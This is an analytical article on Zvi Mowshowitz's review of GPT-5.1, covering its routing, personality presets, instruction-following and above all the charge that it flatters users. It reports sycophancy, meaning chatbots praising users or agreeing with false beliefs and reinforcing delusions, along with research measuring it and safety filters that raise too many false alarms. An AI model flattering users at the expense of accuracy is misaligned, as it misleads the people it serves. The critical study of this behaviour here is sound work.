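# Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2025 review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1

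## What OpenAI released and how Mowshowitz reviewed it

GPT-5.1 is an update to the language models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI released it in two versions on 12 November 2025, three months after GPT-5. GPT-5.1 Instant was the fast default model for chat, and GPT-5.1 Thinking was a reasoning model that worked through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, after newer models had replaced it.

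Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter with long, opinionated coverage of AI. Besides a weekly roundup, he writes separate posts on major model releases, in which he quotes the developer's claims and other people's reactions and adds his own judgements. He published his review of GPT-5.1, *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, on 18 November 2025. Custom instructions are directions that a user writes once and ChatGPT applies to every conversation, and "glazing" is internet slang for heaping unearned praise on someone. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5 but was otherwise only a little better, and was less pleasant to talk to for users like him.

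### Why OpenAI changed the tone

The argument over tone goes back to GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model that some users loved for its warmth. OpenAI released an update to it on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had wanted to make the default personality feel more intuitive, but the updated model was "overly flattering or agreeable". Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks. Mowshowitz uses "4o" as shorthand for this whole pattern of behaviour.

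GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI presented it as a single system that switches between quick answers and longer reasoning. Many users found it cold. OpenAI had begun to retire GPT-4o but brought it back because some paying subscribers wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred the old one's style. Later that month, OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5. The Decoder, in *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, reported that the model would use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests showed no rise in flattery.

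GPT-5.1 was the larger attempt to join the two. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's final retirement from ChatGPT, it said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and its successor GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, which would be about 800,000 of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI was citing in late 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that they were protesting again, partly because the newer model still seemed cold to them.

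The OpenAI Podcast episode *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what the company thought was wrong with GPT-5. It came out on 2 December, three weeks after GPT-5.1's release. The guests were Christina Kim, a research lead in post-training (the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text), and Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour. Users had told OpenAI that GPT-5 was less warm and had weaker intuition. Romaniuk said the team looked into this and found several causes, some of which had little to do with how the model wrote.

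One was that ChatGPT did not carry forward enough of what users had said earlier. A person who mentioned having a terrible day might find that the model had lost this ten turns later, which people experienced as coldness. Another was the automatic switch between the chat model and the reasoning model, which had different styles. Romaniuk gave the example of a user who is talking through a bad day and then mentions a cancer diagnosis, at which point ChatGPT switches to the reasoning model and gives a clinical answer. (OpenAI had already changed part of this before GPT-5.1. Its release notes for 3 October describe sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of to reasoning models, as before.) The team also heard that GPT-5 did not retain custom instructions. Romaniuk thinks people don't much mind a model's quirks as long as it stops when they tell it to.

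This retrospective comes from OpenAI staff on the company's own podcast and includes no measurements. Still, it complicates the story that OpenAI gave users the praise they wanted, because engineers could fix forgetting and abrupt switching without making replies kinder. OpenAI also changed the wording, which is what readers of sample answers see. A review that relies on single replies will tend to miss a fix that shows up only after several turns of conversation.

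### Instant, Thinking and Auto

In its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI described Instant as warmer by default, more conversational and better at following instructions. To demonstrate the last point, it showed a user asking for six-word answers only. GPT-5's first reply has six words, but its second, on where to travel, gives six words about Japan and then adds several more sentences. All three of Instant's replies have six words. OpenAI also said that Instant could now decide to think before answering a harder question, and that this led to significant gains on tests of mathematics and programming. "Thinking" here means generating intermediate reasoning before writing the reply, which takes time.

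OpenAI's main promise for GPT-5.1 Thinking was that it would better match its effort to the difficulty of the task. OpenAI compared it with GPT-5 Thinking on a representative spread of ChatGPT tasks, with both models at the Standard setting. The new model took about half as long on the quickest tasks and about twice as long on the longest. Lenny Eusebi, one of the people Mowshowitz quotes, noticed the longer waits and said some answers took so long that it was almost worth turning to another task. OpenAI also said that Thinking's explanations would contain less jargon and that its default tone was warmer and more empathetic.

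ChatGPT has a third setting, Auto, which sends each question to Instant or Thinking so the user doesn't have to choose. The release was confusing because Instant can also decide for itself whether to think. Mowshowitz asked, "wasn't that what Auto was for?" The blogger Simon Willison had wondered whether OpenAI was dropping its router altogether, in a short post called *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the same title as the OpenAI document it discusses.

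It was not. In that document, the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), a supplement to the report on GPT-5's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that Auto would continue to route each query to the more suitable model. Auto's choice comes first, and the model it picks then settles how much to think:

| Setting the user picks | Which model answers | What that model then settles |
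| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto | Instant or Thinking, as the router chooses | Whether to think (Instant) or for how long (Thinking) |
| Instant | Instant | Whether to think first |
| Thinking | Thinking | How long to think |

Both mechanisms exist to spend more effort on harder questions, but neither makes the other redundant. Someone who selects Instant by hand bypasses Auto, leaving only Instant's own mechanism. The same goes for developers who use OpenAI's programming interface, where, as Willison pointed out, Auto does not exist. Willison still found the arrangement more confusing than GPT-5's, which is hard to dispute. On the podcast, Kim said that people assume GPT-5.1 is one set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), when it is a reasoning model, a lighter reasoning model and a switcher that is itself a model. The arrangement may also help keep ChatGPT's tone consistent,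 though neither guest drew the connection. If Instant can handle a moderately hard question by thinking briefly, ChatGPT has less need to switch to a model with a different manner.

Mowshowitz also had a reservation about Thinking. Users could still set its effort by hand, from Light to Heavy, but a model that adjusts its thinking time to the question takes over part of a decision users used to make. He thought this good "if and only if the router is sufficiently good". OpenAI's speed figures show that thinking time varies more than before, but not whether the extra time goes to the questions that need it.

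OpenAI released GPT-5.1 first to paying users on the Pro, Plus, Go and Business plans, then to free and logged-out users. Enterprise and education customers had seven days to switch it on early before it became their only default. Paid subscribers could still choose GPT-5 from a menu of older models for three months, which OpenAI said would give people time to compare and adapt. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because users had "openly rebelled" at earlier changes to ChatGPT's personality, as Axios observed in *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer*.

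### How Mowshowitz made the review

The day after the release, Mowshowitz said he wanted time to assess the model properly and expected to post his review on Monday, 17 November. He posted it on Tuesday, 18 November, six days after the release. This date follows from *AI #143*, his roundup for that week, where he wrote that he had covered GPT-5.1 "on Tuesday" and which also covers GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released on Wednesday, 19 November.

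Mowshowitz started with the examples in OpenAI's announcement, which compares answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to four prompts: a request for help with stress, the six-word rule, a question about two baseball statistics, and a worry about spilled coffee. He said which answer he preferred in each pair. He also tried every prompt except the six-word rule on Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, tried the coffee prompt on xAI's Grok, and reported how they responded.

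The baseball question is the best example of the procedure. The user asks for an explanation of BABIP, which measures how often a ball hit into play becomes a hit, and wRC+, which rates a batter's overall contribution against a league average of 100. GPT-5 gives the BABIP formula in abbreviations, with a key underneath. GPT-5.1 Thinking writes the formula out in words and gives a longer answer overall. OpenAI offered this as an example of reduced jargon. Mowshowitz preferred the older answer because, he argued, anyone who asks about BABIP already knows that AB means at-bats and K means strikeouts. Gemini's answer was closer to GPT-5's, and Claude's was even shorter and didn't explain the abbreviations. These comparisons help separate what was peculiar to GPT-5.1 from what most chatbots did with a prompt in November 2025. Mowshowitz knows baseball, though, and a newcomer might well prefer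 the longer answer.

The rest of the evidence comes mostly from other people. Mowshowitz keeps a reaction thread for new models, and he printed every reply in it, along with comments he had gathered elsewhere. He also included endorsements that OpenAI had published from coding companies, which he warned were "highly cherry picked", and a summary of a Reddit question session in which OpenAI posted 59 replies to about 1,100 comments. He was using the model himself too, and said at the end that he was still trying it out to get more data.

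Mowshowitz's method is a weak test of whether GPT-5.1 flatters users. A language model's answers vary from run to run, and he appears to have judged one answer per model per prompt, knowing which model had written it. He reports no fresh runs of OpenAI's four prompts on GPT-5.1. Instead, he relied on answers that OpenAI had picked, and he assumed it had picked ones that made the model look good. He argues that the choice is itself revealing, because if OpenAI thinks these answers are good, "that is a very bad sign". This is a reasonable inference about what OpenAI was aiming for, but it doesn't show much about how often GPT-5.1 writes that way.

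Mowshowitz also does not mention that OpenAI's samples seem to come from accounts with stored personal details, which Claude and Gemini presumably lacked in the comparisons. The answer on stress addresses the user as Ron and refers to recent troubles that aren't in the prompt, and both baseball answers offer, unprompted, to discuss the Blue Jays. A familiar tone that grates on an outside reader might have suited the person who supplied those details, but the printed samples are not enough to tell.

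The replies in the thread come from people who follow an AI commentator and felt strongly enough to write. Mowshowitz concedes that small upgrades are hard to judge from such reports, because people are often describing what chatbots in general, or the previous model, could already do, and only partly what changed. The replies contradict each other about length. Tom Bytedani complained that GPT-5.1 "yaps way too much", while another user had been able to delete a standing request for concise answers. Mowshowitz guessed that custom instructions and ChatGPT's memory of past chats were overriding the defaults. If he was right, the replies describe many differently configured versions of GPT-5.1, and few describe the one a new user would get.

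Mowshowitz wrote that he had not had "an overt glazing problem" in his own conversations, and that this was presumably because his custom instructions put a lot of weight on avoiding flattery. He could therefore learn something from his own use about how well GPT-5.1 follows instructions, but very little about its default tone. He relied on OpenAI's samples and other users' reports to judge the tone.

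## The warmer default tone and the charge of flattery

Mowshowitz found GPT-5.1's warmer tone sometimes condescending and sometimes plain flattery. He based most of this criticism on OpenAI's sample answers about stress and spilled coffee.

### The stress and coffee answers

In the first sample, a user says they feel stressed and asks for relaxation tips. GPT-5 goes straight to the tips and sorts them by how long they take, from a minute of deep breathing to journalling or a warm bath. GPT-5.1 Instant opens with "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal" and mentions everything Ron has going on lately, then sorts its tips by how the stress feels, for instance "if your mind feels scattered". Mowshowitz found GPT-5.1's answer condescending. He thought GPT-5's was pretty good and also preferred its tips.

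The tips from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 overlap a lot, though. Both suggest counted breathing, naming five things you can see, going outside, music, stretching and a warm shower. GPT-5's list is longer and includes, for example, a break from screens. The dispute is mostly about one opening sentence. It also extends beyond OpenAI, because Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Mowshowitz much the same answer as GPT-5.1, starting with the same breathing exercise. Claude 4.5 gave no tips and asked what kind of stress it was and what was causing it.

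John Gruber, a technology blogger, had objected to the same sentence on the day of the release, in Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025). He called the new default "a glaring regression" and argued that ChatGPT has no idea what is going on in Ron's life, so its sympathy is phony. If ChatGPT had stored details about Ron, as seems likely, Gruber's literal claim is wrong. But the sentence mentions no specific circumstance and none of the tips depends on one, so ChatGPT could send the same reply to anybody.

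Gruber also suspected that OpenAI had toned down GPT-5 because it saw the earlier manner as addictive for some people, and had then given in to demand. He called the pretend-friend style "emotional junk food". His own remedy was the Efficient preset, a ready-made personality that answered the same prompt with no sympathy. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that users had complained of overfamiliarity.

The second sample is where Mowshowitz makes the charge of flattery. A user has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting and asks whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5.1 Thinking replies "no, they didn't" and gives four numbered reassurances:

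| GPT-5.1's reassurance | Mowshowitz's view | Nearest thing in GPT-5's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The user is imagining the judgement; most people won't remember the spill | Fine | People overestimate how much others notice |
| 2. Staying in the meeting was competence; most people would crumble a bit | Glazing | The user "kept going", which is "competent, not clumsy" |
| 3. Small imperfections make the user more likable | Glazing | None |
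| 4. Anyone who noticed saw a blip, and probably respected the user for powering through | Fine | Others were busy with their own notes and anxieties |

Mowshowitz's only explanation for drawing the line there is that the second and third points are "spinning" and that the other models gave only the first and fourth. He probably draws it there because the first and fourth answer the question, which was about what other people thought, while the second and third present an accident as an achievement. A commenter on the review gave a better argument than his, which is that the dubious claims make the sound one harder to believe because the same system produced them all.

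The contrast with GPT-5 is weaker than Mowshowitz makes it. GPT-5 also praised the user for carrying on, and suggested retelling the story as having "handled an annoying curveball and still showed up". This is a milder form of the second point, yet he calls GPT-5's answer fine. It is also odd that he accepts the fourth point, since the line about colleagues' respect has no more evidence behind it than the line about competence. Both answers also go beyond what the user said about the meeting. The user's question implies that people saw the stain but doesn't say how the meeting went, so the user may have said nothing and left early. Yet GPT-5 tells them to write down something they did well in the meeting, and GPT-5.1 congratulates them on their resilience.

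The two replies still differ. GPT-5.1 ranks the user above most people and claims that the spill made them more likable, while GPT-5 does neither. GPT-5 writes that most people "probably" didn't think badly of the user, and GPT-5.1 makes the same point without hedging. GPT-5 also offers practical help, such as keeping a stain pen and a spare top at the office, while GPT-5.1 offers reassurance and tells the user to take a breath. The newer answer flatters more, but the older one also flatters. Mowshowitz thought Claude's reply to the same prompt was far more empathetic while making the same basic point. If so, the extra praise wasn't needed for warmth, but he doesn't print that reply, so readers can't check his comparison.

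### What users reported

People who wrote to Mowshowitz described flattery in their own chats, which OpenAI hadn't selected as samples. A user called Daniel said a question he had asked before now got "a full paragraph about how awesome the question was". He thought training a model to fawn was unethical, since GPT-5 had shown that nobody needed it. Jean Leon picked the Efficient preset and still got a reply beginning "good question". Lenny Eusebi also got "sycophantic vibes", but said the model didn't open every response with a paragraph of praise.

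The writer Patrick McKenzie reported a more worrying example. In one long chat about painting a model, he kept saying that he lacked the paint or the skill to follow the earlier advice and had substituted something else, and GPT-5.1 kept praising him. He needed to know whether the substitutes would work, and praise can displace that information. Mowshowitz called the conversation "rather egregious". He would tolerate an occasional paragraph of fawning, but thought a pattern of it should be impossible. A handful of reports can't establish a pattern, especially when Daniel and Eusebi disagree about how often the fawning happens.

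Plenty of others liked the new tone. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, said that GPT-5.1 Thinking was "very, very good" and that OpenAI had smoothed out the "extreme wonkery" of earlier reasoning models without losing the intellect. Most people who replied to him agreed. Alex Finn found it the most creative and enjoyable model yet, and argued that people need to feel comfortable with an AI that works for them all day. A user called Fleeting Bits tried it for emotional and life advice and thought it much better than GPT-5. This praise does little to rebut the charge of flattery, because people often enjoy being flattered.

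Reports of the model disagreeing with users are better evidence. Damian Tatum discussed a family problem with GPT-5.1, and together they came up with a new business as the solution. After they had examined the idea closely, the model made a good case that Tatum would be miserable running it. Mowshowitz suggested that a model with GPT-4o's nature might be better at noticing this sort of thing. Another user, Placeholder, wrote that the model "actually has a backbone and pushes back now". But Placeholder had written custom instructions telling it not to act as an echo chamber, so this shows that the model follows instructions and is little evidence of its default behavior.

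A third admirer, Ricco, said that OpenAI had fixed the model's inability to talk like a human while thinking, with no apparent loss of intelligence. Mowshowitz replied that talking like a human had never threatened intelligence. He worried instead about how people want AIs to talk to them, and about sycophancy.

### Whether training for warmth makes models sycophantic

That reply treats warmth as harmless in itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested that assumption in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, more than three months before GPT-5.1 came out. *Nature* published the final version under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

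The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five existing models, including GPT-4o, by training them further on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

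The warm models made more mistakes on all four. On plain questions, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London", for the capital of France), and 12.1 points when the user stated a false belief and expressed an emotion.

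Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and sometimes better. Instructing models to be warm, with no further training, produced similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

Ibrahim and colleagues' results partly support Mowshowitz on intelligence. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on the knowledge test. But they got more plain questions wrong, where the user had offered no opinion to agree with. If GPT-5.1's training worked the same way, it could have made the model less accurate as well as more sycophantic.

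OpenAI may have made GPT-5.1 warmer in a different way. Ibrahim and colleagues say that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training, and they don't claim that every way of making a model warm has these effects. Their warm style also included "validating language", so the training examples contained some of what Mowshowitz would call glazing. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) examines whether the damage comes from empathy itself or from how researchers build the training data. Cheung and Yang wrote examples in which a disagreeable user gets a warm, calming reply. They also report that ordinary warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

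Anthropic has described a similar tension in its commercial models. In late 2025 it had its newer models continue older conversations, some of which had already gone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of cases and the larger Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic attributed this to a trade-off between friendliness and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive. Opus 4.5 still did very well on Anthropic's other sycophancy test, in which one model plays a user across dozens of exchanges, so the size of the trade-off depends on how one measures it.

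These experiments also differ from the coffee answer because Ibrahim and colleagues mostly measured wrong answers to factual questions, while Mowshowitz was complaining about praise. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four personas for a model and found that how readily a persona gave up a correct answer under pressure did not reliably predict how generously it judged a user's work. GPT-5.1 could therefore gush over McKenzie's painting and still keep a correct factual answer under pressure, or the reverse.

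Removing the warmth also has a downside. *FIGS* (2026), a test built to catch sycophancy without penalising empathy, compared newer models under an ordinary prompt and under one that told them to be factual. The factual prompt reduced sycophancy but made every model worse at acknowledging feelings where that was appropriate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, the rate of such failures rose from 0.9% to 25.5%. Gruber would probably still prefer the factual prompt, but someone who had just had a bad day might not.

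None of these studies scored GPT-5.1, and direct measurements of its sycophancy are hard to find. The closest is HumaneBench, which used 800 prompts to test whether 15 models protect users' well-being. According to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 were among only four models whose safeguards held when the testers told them to disregard well-being. That is reassuring about serious harm, but a model could pass and still flatter users. Anthropic also reported that its Claude 4.5 models beat all other leading models on an open sycophancy test in November 2025, but did not name the other models in its text. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.1 covers a related but different problem, emotional reliance, meaning replies that feed unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT.

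The evidence is better for GPT-5, the model GPT-5.1 replaced. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 was among the two best models on Spiral-Bench, which simulates 30 conversations with an impressionable user. It scored over 86 points, while the lowest score cited was 22.4, for a DeepSeek model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Daniel was therefore right that OpenAI already had a model that fawned less than GPT-4o. No one has measured whether GPT-5.1 lost some of that improvement, or how much.

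### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Pliny the Liberator, who is known for getting models to break their safety rules, wrote that "the essence of 4o is prevalent in 5.1". Mowshowitz answered, "Oh no." People campaigning online under #Keep4o mostly disagreed with Pliny. One of them, Delegost, accused the new model of censorship, therapy-speak and risk aversion, and said the authentic voice was gone. Another, Selta, said that no preset could replace the way GPT-4o had adapted to each person. Selta was also upset about losing GPT-5, despite not having liked it.

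These complaints conflict less than they seem to. In the coffee answer, GPT-5.1 tells the user that their brain "catastrophizes" and offers to "coach" them through it. Mowshowitz reads this as flattery in GPT-4o's style, but a GPT-4o loyalist could read it as therapy-speak. A model can compliment users as GPT-4o did without going along with whatever they want, and many of the loyalists were angry about the new guardrails. Both campaigners said that OpenAI was ignoring its users. Mowshowitz thought the company was listening to them but disagreed with them.

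Janus, a pseudonymous commentator on the character of AI models, traced the trouble to the launch of ChatGPT. When Roon, who works at OpenAI, asked what the company had lied about, Janus pointed to the idea that AI is intelligence without agency, which a company can shape into whatever is most convenient and least threatening for the mass market. On this view, OpenAI released a personality without accepting the responsibilities that came with it, and users who grew attached to GPT-4o were bound to rebel when the company took it away.

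Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI doesn't seem to understand what it is doing in this sense. But he thought it unreasonable to expect the company to turn down so much money, and he understood its early choices, given how limited GPT-3.5 was and how uncertain the legal and cultural reaction was. He also thought Janus put too little blame on how OpenAI had trained and handled GPT-4o. This seems to explain the fight over GPT-5.1 better, because OpenAI had told users for years that ChatGPT was only a language model, but the mass campaign came when it tried to retire one especially ingratiating version. Janus's account better explains why presets failed to satisfy people like Selta, who felt they were losing someone in particular.

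The same anger dominated OpenAI's question session on Reddit. The company skipped the most popular comments, which tended to be hostile. Reddit's filters hid OpenAI's answers until somebody approved them, and users then downvoted many of them, making them very hard to find. By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI conceded that its safety filters raised too many false alarms, but said it preferred these to missed dangers and would keep routing sensitive conversations to safer models. It had no concrete plan for the promised adult mode. It also said it could not keep GPT-4o in its old form because the psychological risk was too great.

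On that last point Mowshowitz sided with OpenAI, on both ethical and business grounds. He considered the argument that GPT-4o did a little good for many people and serious harm to only a few, but didn't think it worked in practice. He thought some safeguards were necessary and that most users didn't mind them, and he blamed much of the anger on how badly OpenAI had implemented them. Complaints about personality continued with the next model. In *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, he reported that people strongly disliked GPT-5.2's personality and called the model heavily constrained.

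An unnamed reader of the GPT-5.1 review objected more sharply that OpenAI was presenting these dangers as peculiar to GPT-4o when they were fundamental to its whole business. Later research supports the first part of this objection, that the dangers were not peculiar to GPT-4o. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat transcripts from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and had a range of models reply at 589 points in those conversations. Every model did better than the original chatbots on delusion and sycophancy, but all still showed some of the harmful behaviour, and newer or larger models were not consistently better.

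Anthropic has the same problem. Its 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, figures that Willison highlighted on his blog. New training data helped Anthropic halve the rate in relationship advice between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the rate fell in other areas too. This shows that a company can reduce sycophancy through training. The reader's claim about OpenAI's business is harder to check, since it depends on whether a company that needs people to enjoy its chatbot will keep choosing to make those improvements.

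## Personality presets and custom instructions

People who disliked GPT-5.1's default tone could change it. ChatGPT already had a menu of presets, and OpenAI expanded it to eight when it released the new model:

| Preset | ChatGPT's short description | Change with GPT-5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Balanced style and tone | Updated |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty | Updated and renamed from Listener |
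| Efficient | Concise and plain | Updated and renamed from Robot |
| Professional | Polished and precise | New |
| Candid | Direct and encouraging | New |
| Quirky | Playful and imaginative | New |
| Nerdy | Exploratory and enthusiastic | Renamed from Nerd, otherwise unchanged |
| Cynical | Cynical and sarcastic | Renamed from Cynic, otherwise unchanged |

### Simo's case and Mowshowitz's objections

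Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, argued for the presets that day in an essay, *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* (2025). She wrote that no single personality could suit all of ChatGPT's users, since some want neutral, direct answers and others want empathy and conversation. Presets were for the many users who prefer a simple choice to a long list of settings, and custom instructions for those who want finer control.

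Simo also wrote that most people want both styles at different times. They want one assistant that adapts to the subject, with more empathy about health and more directness in a search. A preset is a clumsy way to get that, because it applies to every chat until the user changes it.

She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, but that this would clearly be a bad idea. She thought an AI should likewise challenge people as well as adapt to them. She also worried that some users might grow attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. She said OpenAI's research showed that such cases were extremely rare, and that the company was consulting clinicians and an expert council about them.

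Simo said that where to draw the line on customisation was a central question inside OpenAI, but she didn't say where the company had drawn it. Two readers who commented on her essay would probably draw it differently from her. One described ChatGPT as something like a friend, said it had strengthened their human relationships, and hoped OpenAI would favour adult choice over paternalism. The other wanted pushback from people and consistency from tools. No preset is advertised as agreeing with everything, but a user can ask for that in custom instructions, and a model that is better at following instructions will do it more reliably.

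Mowshowitz thought "one size fits all" was the wrong metaphor. He described the presets as one size with an adjustable personality, and said that users change size when they move between Instant, Thinking and Pro, OpenAI's most powerful option. OpenAI agrees with him on the facts. It writes on its help page about personalities that a preset doesn't change what ChatGPT can do, its safety rules, or the style of outputs like code or a draft email. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since Simo was talking about tone.

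His complaint about the labels is better. He wondered how "candid" could mean "direct and encouraging", and OpenAI's sample answers support him. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, Candid replies that they probably are, then adds that this is "not a criticism, it's human". Efficient replies, "You are assuming intent from silence." Most people would call the second answer more candid. The Professional sample about a rainy day begins by saying that "curl up mode is absolutely allowed", which doesn't sound polished. At Daring Fireball, Gruber tried Cynical and found it neither cynical nor sarcastic. He also thought Robot had been a better name than Efficient because it made clear that the preset was unemotional.

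### How presets and custom instructions interact

Mowshowitz understood the presets to be "essentially custom instruction templates", and said that people who write their own instructions, or copy someone else's, don't use OpenAI's. He was largely right about what a preset is. OpenAI later published part of the system prompt behind Nerdy, which is text placed before a conversation to guide the model's behavior. In it, OpenAI told ChatGPT to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor", and a user could have written much the same thing in custom instructions.

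According to OpenAI's help page, a preset works alongside custom instructions and saved memories, so Mowshowitz was wrong if he meant that a user's own instructions switch the preset off. A memory that conflicts with the preset, such as a preference for serious answers, may override or weaken the preset's visible traits. Instructions given during a chat can do the same. Someone who writes custom instructions and leaves the menu on Friendly therefore gets a mixture of both.

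Combining a preset with custom instructions can go wrong, as Gruber found before GPT-5.1 came out. He had written custom instructions asking for a neutral tone, no pretence of friendship and the manner of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and they helped a little. After he switched to the Robot preset, the same instructions made things worse, because ChatGPT began to announce that it was giving him the facts without sentimentality, just as he liked. He deleted the instructions and kept the preset. Jean Leon, the user who got "good question" under Efficient, instead had to add custom instructions to the preset.

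Gruber also ran OpenAI's stress prompt under GPT-5.1's Efficient preset. The answer began "Quick, simple ways to reduce stress" and went straight to seven suggestions, starting with slower breathing and relaxed shoulders, with no emoji or sympathy. This was one run on one account, and OpenAI's warm sample came from a different account, apparently one with personal details stored. But Gruber also ran the prompt under Cynical, and that answer included "someone has to care about you not unraveling", so the account alone doesn't explain why Efficient was so plain. A preset can remove the default warmth, though Leon's experience shows it doesn't always.

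### Whether GPT-5.1 follows instructions better

Simo admitted that custom instructions had not always worked. ChatGPT might keep using a punctuation mark the user had banned, or drift from the personality they had described. With GPT-5.1, she wrote, the instructions would "stick across multiple turns". Mowshowitz said this "seems legit so far" and counted it among the clearest improvements in the release.

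OpenAI's own demonstration was the six-word exchange. Counting the words in each reply gives:

| What the user sends | Words in GPT-5's reply | Words in GPT-5.1 Instant's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The six-word rule | 6 | 6 |
| Where to travel this summer | 44 | 6 |
| Why there | 6 | 6 |

GPT-5 broke the six-word rule once, on the question that most invites a longer answer, and then followed it again, so it still had the instruction but applied it inconsistently. GPT-5.1 obeyed the rule but gave a less useful answer. It used its six words on travel to name five countries, so when the user asked "why there?", it could only list generic attractions such as scenery and cuisine. GPT-5 had suggested Japan and could give reasons for it. GPT-5.1's tradeoff is reasonable if the user really wants six words.

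Mowshowitz said this was nice if it was consistent. Three replies are too few to show that, and the user had typed the rule into the chat only a few lines earlier. Custom instructions have to work in much longer conversations and on subjects the user didn't anticipate. Better evidence comes from users such as Placeholder, whose old instruction against acting as an echo chamber began to work with GPT-5.1. Jarad Johnson also told Mowshowitz that the model followed instructions much better. These are impressions, but both users were comparing GPT-5.1 with what they had used before.

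### The em dash

The best-known test of instruction-following was the em dash, which many readers associated with AI writing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of its growing use in medical preprints, notes that most keyboards have no key for it. People therefore tend to use it deliberately, while a language model can produce it as easily as a comma.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced as a "small-but-happy win" that ChatGPT would finally comply when users banned em dashes in their custom instructions. OpenAI confirmed that the improvement depended on an explicit instruction, heise online reported in *Sam Altman: ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes*. Ordinary answers still had them. GPT-5.1's sample answer about stress has six, and GPT-5's has five.

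Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked whether OpenAI had solved the underlying problems of chatbot personalities and reinforcement learning from human feedback (which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly), or "just patched" em dashes, the most useful sign of text that people shouldn't trust. Mowshowitz thought the question apt. He said it was presumably a good sign if OpenAI had found a general way to make the model respect stated preferences. A user called Effie Klimi gave him some reason to doubt this when she found that GPT-5.1 used fewer em dashes but seemed to compensate with many more colons.

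Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, independently tested whether models obey an instruction not to use em dashes, though the tests didn't include GPT-5.1. Models from five companies wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from before GPT-5, normally used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and still used 3.86 when told not to use any. GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, used none under the same instruction. So OpenAI fixed the problem somewhere between those two models, which is consistent with Altman's announcement but doesn't show that the fix came with GPT-5.1. Freeburg also put the instruction in the request for each essay, which is an easier test than a standing instruction in a long chat.

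Freeburg's explanation for the em dashes is relevant to Gwern's question. Models learn from a great deal of text in Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and lists, where various dashes separate one unit from the next. Freeburg suggests that this habit leads models to use em dashes in prose, and that later training can strengthen or suppress it. The link to Markdown is speculative, but the effect of later training has better support, because Meta's Llama 3.1 used a few em dashes before that training and none after it. If developers can adjust em dash use this way, its disappearance is weak evidence that they have fixed anything else in a chatbot's style.

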